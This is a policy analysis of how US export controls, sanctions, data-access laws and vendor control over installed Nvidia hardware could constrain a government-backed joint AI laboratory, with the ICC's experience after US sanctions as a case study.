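On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy accelerators almost freely, while embargoed countries remained shut out. All other countries, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members (Poland, Portugal and Austria among them), were in a middle tier with quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic quota as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 high-end accelerators, which a country could double by reaching an agreement with Washington. The EU wants about 100,000 accelerators in each of its planned gigafactories, so one in Poland would have used up even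 the doubled quota.

The diffusion rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and claimed authority over some weights that foreign laboratories trained on American chips. A joint project could therefore have needed an American licence to share its model with its members.

None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, during which BIS could presumably have brought the quotas back by withdrawing the announcement. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notice to Congress that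 its non-enforcement policy required.

The announcement also left exporters unsure whether BIS was still enforcing its 2023 requirement on parent companies, because the diffusion rule had moved that requirement into a new part of the regulations. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the confusion, which lasted about a year. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied, wherever the subsidiary was located. It added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

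Another rule changed because of a trade deal. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist restrictions to affiliates of the listed companies, and in November it suspended the extension for a year. In exchange, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since prolonged the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. A joint project's legal position could change through a similar bargain between two governments that have no seat on its board.

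The latest change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS announced this rule on 15 November 2026, filed it on the 16th and published it on the 19th, when it took effect, so press reports give different dates. The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, including the country quotas and the general control on model weights, so for most European buyers the law is looser than it was on paper in early 2025. But it also adds two controls that matter to a project with several sites and many kinds of user.

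The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could therefore legally rent one in another country. Under the new interim final rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives large amounts of computing power, directly or indirectly, to an organisation whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", including those in Europe, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

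A large amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By Perkins Coie's conversion rate, that is about 760 high-end H100-generation accelerators. Five of Nvidia's 72-accelerator Blackwell racks would exceed the limit. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, so a project couldn't stay under the limit by spreading the work over several sites. It also couldn't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a little American content.

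The other new control requires a licence for advanced chips to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

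### What a licence can require

A government can allow a sale on conditions instead of forbidding it outright. The most detailed recent example is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell accelerators to China. It now decides case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, provided that the exporter certifies that a long list of conditions has been met.

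Under the volume cap, buyers in China and Macau together may receive no more than half of the processing power that the vendor has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s in the United States, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises only when Americans buy more of that chip, so it stops rising once they move to a newer one.

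The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay any order for use in the United States, including new orders, or divert foundry capacity from American users. A Chinese buyer with a licence may therefore still have to wait if an American company places an order after it.

Several other conditions concern the people who use the chips:

- The buyer must screen its customers and keep military and blacklisted users from logging in remotely.
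- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.
- A buyer that rents out computing power must not transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user who is not named on the licence, or without BIS's authorisation.
- Such a buyer must also deny military and blacklisted users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

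Finally, the buyer's building must be secure, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then have to find another. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for the test. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump had imposed a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips, so the testing requirement also raised tariff revenue.

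BIS wrote these conditions for China and Macau, and they do not apply to American allies. But because they are already in a rule, BIS could easily copy them into another licence. If it attached them to the licence for a joint project's next cluster, the project would have to tell BIS about some of its users, and might need permission before giving the finished model to a new member. If the charter leaves that decision to the governing body, the licence would amount to capture. The members could refuse the terms, but then they would not get the chips.

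### Sanctions, data requests and priority orders

Sanctions apply to people and organisations, whereas export rules apply mostly to goods. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a US president who declares a national emergency can forbid Americans and American companies to deal with a named foreigner. An American cloud company would then have to close that person's account even if no controlled chip was involved, as happened to officials of an international court. If the director of a joint project were sanctioned, they could lose access to the project's computers.

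BIS has a similar tool in its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It can add a foreign organisation for training AI models on behalf of a Chinese party if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, it can do this even if nobody has broken an export rule.

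The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even data stored in Europe, if an American court or prosecutor makes a valid demand in a criminal case. The provider can ask a court to cancel the order if it conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. The Act can help officials observe a project, but it does not let them stop one by shutting down a service. A project can limit what the provider is able to hand over by encrypting its files and keeping the keys. This works well for stored files but less well for a training run, because ordinary chips have to decrypt data before they can use it.

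Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. A laboratory run by governments probably faces a greater risk from American intelligence agencies, which work under other laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

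A joint project's orders could also be delayed under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US government give priority to orders it considers necessary for national defence. This power, like most in the Act, expires unless Congress periodically renews it. A company that receives a priority order must normally accept it and deliver it before its other orders if the dates conflict. The Act also protects the company from damages for the delay, at least in American courts. In 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India complained that American priority orders were keeping vaccine supplies from his company, although the United States had not banned their export. As more chip production moves to the United States, such orders will affect more of a joint project's supply chain.

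Some members of Congress wanted to go further and require chip makers to offer their accelerators to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put this proposal, the GAIN AI Act, in its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act in December. A month later BIS, which did not need a vote in Congress, included a similar condition in its rule on H200 sales to China.

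### Controls in other supplier states

Other supplier states have fewer ways to single out a joint project, since they mostly control things the project would not buy directly. The Dutch government requires licences to export ASML's advanced lithography machines outside the EU. Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment since 2023. South Korea requires government approval for foreign transfers of certain memory technologies it considers essential to its economy, but this mainly covers know-how, and the finished memory usually reaches the buyer inside an accelerator. These rules would matter more if the project tried to build its own chip factory.

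Taiwan controls exports of strategic goods and in 2025 added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip maker, to its own blacklist. Because TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, Taiwan's government has more legal power over them than any government except that of the United States. Using that power would be risky, because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and most of TSMC's large customers are American.

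China's power comes from materials. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the American rule covers foreign-made chips. Squire Patton Boggs report that when China suspended these controls, it also promised general licences for gallium, germanium and other materials to American users and their suppliers around the world. A European laboratory would benefit indirectly if its chips came from one of those suppliers, but the promise doesn't extend to the laboratory itself.

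### A laboratory in the Netherlands with a site in Malaysia

Suppose that a treaty creates a laboratory with its seat in the Netherlands. It opens a second site in Malaysia, employs Brazilian researchers and has a partner institute in China. It uses Nvidia's newest accelerators, and neither the laboratory nor the institute is on an American blacklist. Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, its position would be roughly this:

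| Step | US licence needed? | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Install accelerators in the Netherlands | No, if no large Chinese use is planned | BIS, by changing the rule |
| Install accelerators in Malaysia | Yes | BIS; perhaps the Dutch government, if they come from the Netherlands |
| Rent accelerators in Malaysia from a US cloud company | No | The cloud company |
| Let Brazilian staff run training jobs | No | BIS, by changing the rule |
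| Ship a server to staff in Brazil | Yes | BIS |
| Give the Chinese institute over 12 million TPP | Yes | BIS |
| Give the institute less than that | Normally no | BIS, by blacklisting it |
| Send accelerators to the institute | Yes | BIS, which presumes refusal |
| Send the institute model weights | Normally no | BIS, if the chips' licence restricts it |

The Malaysian site would cause trouble first. The laboratory has its headquarters in the Netherlands, so it does not qualify for the exemption for American companies. It could apply for a licence and wait, or rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which can bring their own chips into Malaysia without a licence. Renting would be the easiest legal option, but it would make the project more dependent on an American cloud company. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says that exporters using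 the exemption must report every month. A laboratory based in the United States might qualify for the exemption, although BIS wrote it for companies, and a treaty organisation may not count as one.

The new licence applies to chips going to Brazil, so it doesn't prevent a Brazilian researcher from using a machine in the Netherlands or logging in to it from São Paulo. But if Nvidia gave the laboratory controlled technical information about its chips, American law could treat sharing it with a foreign employee as an export to that employee's country. BIS exempted such sharing from its advanced-chip licences in 2023, but the laboratory's lawyers should check that the exemption covers the five new countries.

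For the Chinese institute, the amount of computing power matters most. If the laboratory had 20,000 accelerators of the H100 generation, it could let the institute use about 760 of them, or just under 4 percent, without a licence. The Dutch and Malaysian sites would share this allowance if they ran as one system. It is unclear what counts as computing power "for" the institute. If Dutch staff train a model that the institute helped to design and will receive, BIS could argue that the whole training run was for the institute's benefit.

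Admitting a Chinese partner later would not avoid the control either. Suppose the laboratory fills its Dutch building with accelerators before it has a Chinese partner, and the members vote to admit the institute three years later. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also covers a later change of use, even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The members' vote would not be enough, because the laboratory would also have to ask BIS for permission to put machines it already owned to a new use. BIS says it will review such applications case by case, so it might agree.

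BIS needs Dutch consent to send inspectors into a Dutch laboratory, but it can refuse to license the laboratory's next chip order. This is a serious threat to a laboratory that needs new chips every year or two. Data centres already serving customers covered by the rule had 90 days to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions".

### Whether treaty immunities would help

Governments often give international organisations legal immunities. A typical agreement with the host state protects the organisation from lawsuits, keeps police out of its buildings and makes its archives inviolable. These protections could prevent a Dutch court from ordering the laboratory to hand over its files. They would help very little with export licences. Immunity does not give the laboratory a right to buy anything, and the legal duty to obtain a licence usually falls on Nvidia or a reseller, which has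 no immunity.

Immunity might prevent the United States from fining the laboratory for moving chips to Malaysia without permission, but BIS could still stop the next shipment. Even the protection from fines is uncertain. With narrow exceptions, American law gives such immunity only to organisations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated. The Supreme Court also held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this immunity does not necessarily cover commercial activities.

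Legal protection for data in the cloud is less clear. The laboratory could argue that its files remain part of its inviolable archives even when Microsoft stores them, but an American court could answer that its order is addressed to Microsoft. The laboratory would be safer keeping its most sensitive files on its own machines.

A promise from the supplier state would help much more than immunity. BIS's regulations already allow some shipments to the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom without individual licences, so an exception for a joint AI laboratory would have a precedent. The United States would have to agree to the exception, and BIS could later withdraw it as easily as any other rule unless a treaty or an act of Congress prevented that.

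### The American case and the allied complaint

The United States has a good reason for most of these rules. Banning a Chinese military supplier from buying accelerators achieves little if the company can rent them in Malaysia. BIS says that access to large amounts of computing power could help hostile states develop weapons, plan cyberattacks and spread disinformation. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under its export rules. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

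A joint project would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to get around the controls, because it would have users from many countries, several sites and perhaps a building that police could not enter. Its members would also want to keep their model from being stolen, so they might well adopt user checks and limits on sharing weights that resemble BIS's. Doing so would make a licence easier to get.

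Many allies share the aim but object that the terms change without their consent. When BIS published the diffusion rule, the European Commission protested that EU members should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Governments planning data centres in the other 17 countries had to deal with a quota they had not negotiated, and then with its removal four months later. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is now reviewing the November rule.

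Another complaint is that the rule treats foreign cloud companies worse than their American competitors. A European or Malaysian company needs a licence to bring advanced chips into Malaysia, while an American one can do so by filing reports. BIS justifies the difference by citing the risk of diversion. Gayed, an investment writer who welcomes the rule, says it explicitly favours American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets.

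Allies may not know whom to negotiate with. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. An ally that had spent years building good relations with BIS's staff would not have been talking to the offices that wrote this rule.

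The existence of these laws doesn't mean that Washington will use them. The diffusion rule was the harshest of them for Europe, and BIS never enforced it. The press release announcing the remote-access controls also included a promise to promote American technology around the world, and Washington has an interest in allies buying American chips. But a joint project has to plan its buildings and budgets years ahead, and in less than two years BIS has introduced, abandoned and repealed a worldwide quota system. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

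## What suppliers can do to hardware already installed

Export rules can stop the next shipment of accelerators, but they have much less effect on those already installed. If the project owned a cluster of Nvidia machines in the Netherlands and Nvidia ended all support, a training run in progress would almost certainly still be going later that day. How long it could continue, and so how long the project could hold out in a dispute, depends on what the machines still need from Nvidia and from the company that built the servers.

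### An owned cluster without its vendor

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. Nvidia signs it with a secret key, and the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature. This protects the owner against tampering, but it also prevents anyone except Nvidia from changing the firmware. If Nvidia stopped issuing new versions, the existing one would keep working, because the chip checks the signature against information in its own hardware, without contacting Nvidia. But the project would no longer get fixes. Its engineers could not close a newly discovered security hole in the firmware, even if they knew exactly what was wrong.

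The drivers and libraries are a little more open. Nvidia has published the source code of part of its Linux driver since 2022, so the project could fix some faults itself, but most of CUDA remains closed. Old versions do not expire. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, was the first version to drop support for the Volta chips of 2017, which still run on CUDA 12.

Users who miss software updates mostly lose out on speed improvements. In the June 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry speed test, Nvidia trained a model the size of GPT-3 up to 27 percent faster than it had a year earlier on the same number of H100s, through better software alone. A user who had missed that year's updates would have run at about four fifths of the speed of others with identical machines. The gains usually shrink as a generation of chips ages, and a frontier laboratory writes some of this code itself, so the gap wouldn't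 keep growing at that rate.

Software licences give suppliers only limited leverage over installed hardware. Nvidia's ordinary drivers and CUDA are free, and they run on a whole accelerator without checking for a licence. Nvidia does require a licence for its software that divides an accelerator among several virtual machines, and that software slows down or loses functions without one. A project training large models would rarely divide its chips like this, but one that also served many small users might. Customers can run the licence server themselves, which protects them from a sudden disconnection but not from the licence expiring.

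Attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, is the dependency most likely to cause a sudden stop. Each recent Nvidia accelerator contains a unique key that Nvidia certifies. To check a chip, software requests a signed report from it and compares the report with Nvidia's reference values for approved firmware. Nvidia offers this check as an online service. Customers can also run it themselves with a tool from Nvidia, but the tool normally still fetches the reference values and a list of revoked certificates from Nvidia.

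Ordinary training works without attestation. But to guard against spies, a project may set its systems to release the keys to its data only after a successful attestation check, which makes it more dependent on Nvidia. If Nvidia closed its attestation service or revoked the certificates, new jobs would fail once the project's software stopped accepting old results, possibly within hours. Such a project should keep its own copies of the reference data and decide beforehand what its systems do when Nvidia's service is unavailable.

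Replacement parts run out gradually. They usually come under a support contract, and the field engineers who fit them have diagnostic tools that customers may lack. A project with its own trained technicians could keep running for a long time by taking working parts from broken servers, but one that relied on visiting engineers would have trouble much sooner.

| What the project loses | Effect on a cluster it owns | When it matters |
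|---|---|---|
| New firmware | Security holes stay open | Slowly |
| Driver and library updates | Speed falls behind, and newer software stops working | Slowly |
| Software licences | Some optional tools slow down or stop | When the licence expires |
| Vendor-run attestation | Jobs that require a check will not start | Within hours or days |
| Replacement parts | Servers drop out one by one | Slowly |
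| Field engineers | Repairs take longer, and new systems are hard to install | Slowly, then at the next upgrade |
| New chips | The cluster falls a generation behind | At the next upgrade |

### How long the chips would last without spares

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

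Suppose that every one of those 220 faults destroyed an accelerator and that no replacements arrived. The yearly loss would be

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

and the share still working after three years would be

(1 − 0.091)³ = 75%

The real loss would almost certainly be much smaller. Meta counted interruptions to a job rather than dead chips, and its staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days. Restarting a server clears many GPU errors, and spare memory rows can replace faulty ones. The period may also have come early in the cluster's life, when weak parts tend to fail. If a quarter of the faults were permanent (a guess, since Meta gives no figure), the cluster would lose 2.3 percent of its chips a year and still have 93 percent after three years.

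The loss could be worse, because the 220 faults leave out more than 40 others in different parts of the GPU, and wear may raise the failure rate in later years. In the Blackwell generation, Nvidia also mounts two accelerators and an ordinary processor on one board, so a fault in one accelerator may disable the other. If every fault in the pessimistic calculation disabled both accelerators, only about 56 percent of the chips would survive three years.

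Failure rates also vary a lot between clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2025) followed two Meta clusters of older A100 chips for 11 months and found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one and 2.3 in the other. Counting all 419 interruptions across 2,048 servers, the Llama 3 rate was 3.8. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) compared A100s and H100s in a university supercomputer. Each H100 had memory errors about three times as often as each A100, but its other critical hardware was more reliable. The paper estimates that a large cluster needs about 5 percent more machines than its work requires, to cover those out of service.

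A project could also buy spares in advance. To keep 16,384 accelerators running for three years, it would need about 4,500 spares at the pessimistic rate, or about 1,100 if only a quarter of the faults were permanent. It could run the spares as extra capacity from the start and let the cluster shrink to its planned size as chips failed.

Missing a generation of chips would do far more damage than going without spares. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a peak speed of about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against the H100's 2,000 trillion. If a rival replaced its H100s one for one and the project could not, the project would have 44 percent of the rival's computing power, even if none of its own chips failed. At the pessimistic failure rate of 9.1 percent a year, failures would take between eight and nine years to cause an equal loss. Peak speed is a rough measure, and a rival would not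 necessarily replace every chip, but withholding the next order would still be a much stronger threat than withholding spares.

### When a cloud company owns the machines

A project that rents its accelerators could lose access to them within a day. The cloud company runs the login system, the network and the scheduler, which decides whose jobs run on which machines, so it can revoke the project's credentials and stop its jobs. Some customers of American cloud companies have been cut off this way. Marciniak points out that a provider's terms of service can define when it may suspend an account. Even if the project later won damages, it couldn't enter the data center and restart the machines itself.

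The provider could also slow the project down without cutting off its access. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators wait for each other's results, so the slowest machine or network link limits the speed of the whole run. If the provider scheduled the project on servers far apart in the data centre, or replaced faulty ones a little late, the run would take longer. The project would notice the delay but struggle to prove that it was deliberate. The contract should therefore guarantee a minimum speed on an agreed test as well as a number of chips.

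Saving the model from a sudden cut-off is fairly easy. During training, a laboratory regularly stores a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the other data needed to resume the run. With common training methods, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or about 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy it to another site in about 19 minutes. A petabyte of training data would take about 22 hours. A project that copied its checkpoints out every day would lose at most a day of training, but it would still need somewhere else to run the model.

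Many providers let customers keep the encryption keys for stored files on their own equipment, so the provider cannot read the files. If the project used the provider's key service instead, closing the project's account would also lock the project out of its files. Customer-held keys prevent this only if the project has copies of the files elsewhere, because the provider can still refuse to hand over the encrypted files it stores.

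Confidential computing extends the protection to data in use. The processor and accelerator run the project's work in an area of memory that the provider's administrators and software cannot read, and they encrypt the data passing between the two chips. Nvidia introduced this for its accelerators with the H100. Before sending any keys to the rented machine, the project uses attestation to check that the machine is genuine and the protection is on.

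This doesn't stop the provider from turning the machine off, or from seeing when the chips are busy and how much data goes in and out. Another weakness is that the owner of a rented server always has physical access to it. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with access to a server's memory hardware could break the protection in current Intel and AMD processors and undermine Nvidia's. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

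Confidential computing also makes the project more dependent on the chip vendor. The project no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, but it has to trust Nvidia's certificates and firmware. If the US government forced Nvidia to sign altered firmware, that firmware could still pass the attestation check.

### Whether a vendor can switch off a chip it has sold

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman and physicist, told Reuters that he planned a bill to make vendors track exported AI chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the American tracking proposals and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, but it gave no technical evidence.

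Nvidia denied the accusation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Both sides had a stake in being believed. China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia would lose most of its foreign customers if anyone found a kill switch.

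To disable a chip remotely, a vendor would need code that the chip accepts and a way to deliver it. Nvidia can produce such code because it holds the signing key, and it could deliver the code through a software update, a support connection or a monitoring program. If the cluster was online and gave the vendor that access, the vendor could shut it down within minutes. If the cluster was disconnected, the vendor could not disable it until the project installed an update, unless the chips already contained a hidden timer or similar mechanism. A cautious project would test each update on a few machines for several weeks before installing it everywhere.

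Vendors have restricted their own hardware before. In 2021 Nvidia sold consumer graphics cards that roughly halved their speed when they detected Ethereum mining, though miners got around the limit within about a year. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays for a digital licence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the lithography machines it had sold to TSMC. These cases show that a vendor could build such a feature into an accelerator, but they aren't evidence that Nvidia has done so.

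Testing can't rule out a kill switch either, though it might find one. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and closed firmware, and a hidden function might respond only to a signal that the tester never sends. Researchers also couldn't learn from the hardware whether Nvidia or the US government would ever want to use a kill switch. A project that takes Nvidia's word that there isn't one is relying on the company's commercial interest, which is a good reason for trust in peacetime but gives less protection against a secret government order.

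### Location checks today

Nvidia already supplies software that can show where its chips are. It announced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it as opt-in. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says the tool is free and open-source, monitors the machines' health and checks their integrity cryptographically. According to a report reposted by MEXC, Nvidia says it has no remote kill switch.

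On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a previously voluntary tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

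A joint project that rented from a European neocloud would therefore probably run on monitored machines. It is less clear whether this would be true of a project that owned its cluster. A laboratory that uses its own chips is not a neocloud, but one that sells computing time to its members' companies looks rather like one. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed all the customers affected or said whether they must install the tool on older equipment. It also warns against treating the tool as a GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system.

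Nvidia introduced this requirement less than a year after describing the tool as optional, although no new law obliged it to. A buyer that needs the next generation of chips has little choice but to accept such conditions. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

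EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system judges location partly from communication delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Amsterdam sends a message to a chip and receives a signed reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Real networks add further delays, so the method gives only a maximum distance. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says that developers have already demonstrated such checks on H100s.

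A chip can't reply to outside messages if its cluster is air-gapped to keep outsiders from disturbing it. The project could accept inspections instead, if the supplier and BIS allowed it, or relay the messages through a single closely monitored gateway. Disconnecting the cluster completely would protect best against a remote shutdown, but the project might then not receive its next delivery.

### Proposals in Congress and in research

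The Chip Security Act would legally require verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Congressional leaders want to add it to the annual defence bill with other chip controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the chair's approval was the last the plan needed. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, and the Act is not yet law.

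*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from the Act becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The quoted passage does not exempt allies, and the requirement could also affect a project that moved its older machines from one member state to another. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, but it does not have to be part of the chip. Periodic inspections at the buyer's site would count, and Commerce would choose among the options.

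For a joint project, that choice matters more than the Act's general aim. A chip that regularly reported its location would permanently connect the project to someone outside it, whereas inspectors would only visit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him they could implement the measures, although they never put this in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

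The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, and that the signal-based version protects privacy. More approvals would help a joint project waiting for a licence. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory tracking features could give attackers a new way into the chips, including those in allied countries. The risk would depend on the design, since a program that only measures signal delay is less dangerous than firmware that can also change how the chip runs.

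None of the provisions that Rehman quotes requires a way to switch chips off. However, the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says that the Act would also have Commerce study additional methods, and researchers have proposed some that go much further. In one design, called offline licensing, a chip would do a limited amount of work and then slow down or stop until the owner entered a new signed licence, with no network connection needed. A project that owned such chips would therefore depend on regular renewals, and whoever issued the licences could set new conditions each time.

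*Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, takes a more hopeful view of such mechanisms. It argues that they could let rival governments check each other's use of computing power, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check nuclear sites. CFG admits that no complete system exists, that engineers may be unable to prevent circumvention, and that a cautious buyer might refuse to use the chips over privacy and security concerns.

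Whether this would protect a joint project or weaken it depends largely on who holds the keys. If Nvidia or the Commerce Department held them, it would gain a power over installed chips that, as far as outsiders can tell, it doesn't have today. Alternatively, the members could split a signing key so that, say, five of seven governments had to approve each new licence or rule. No single government could then shut the cluster down, although three together could block a renewal. CFG suggests that a "CERN for AI", a proposed European joint laboratory, could develop the technology itself. But chips take years to design and manufacture, so the laboratory would have to start with accelerators whose firmware only the vendor can sign.

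## Recent cases of suppliers cutting off or restricting customers

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague resembles a joint AI project more closely than any other organization that a supplier state has tried to cut off. Governments created it by treaty to prosecute war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its members include most US allies but not the United States, and it ran for years on American software.

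### The International Criminal Court

*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), an article from the news site Justice Info, describes how heavily the International Criminal Court depended on US suppliers. The prosecutor's office built its evidence system with help from Microsoft. It reviews documents in software from a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract, and stores evidence with a Boston company. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's chief administrator in 2013, recalls that nobody was yet discussing suppliers' nationality. Member states also insisted on zero budget growth, which left little money for alternatives.

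On 6 February 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to sanction Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister a few months earlier. Violating such sanctions can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Khan then lost access to his email and bank accounts (Molly Quell, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, Associated Press, 2025). Court staff told Quell that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

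Microsoft disputes part of this. Microsoft (2025) said on 28 May that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated this to journalists a week later, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court.

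In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further and told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's service, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy, asked Parliament to correct the record and returned to its earlier wording.

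Microsoft denies that it cut off the court, but not that Khan was disconnected. Who disabled the account is still unclear, but this matters less than it might seem, because American law forbade Microsoft to serve Khan and so someone had to disconnect him. If the court did it, the case is arguably more worrying for a joint project, since an international body would have shut out its own official to keep the rest of its service.

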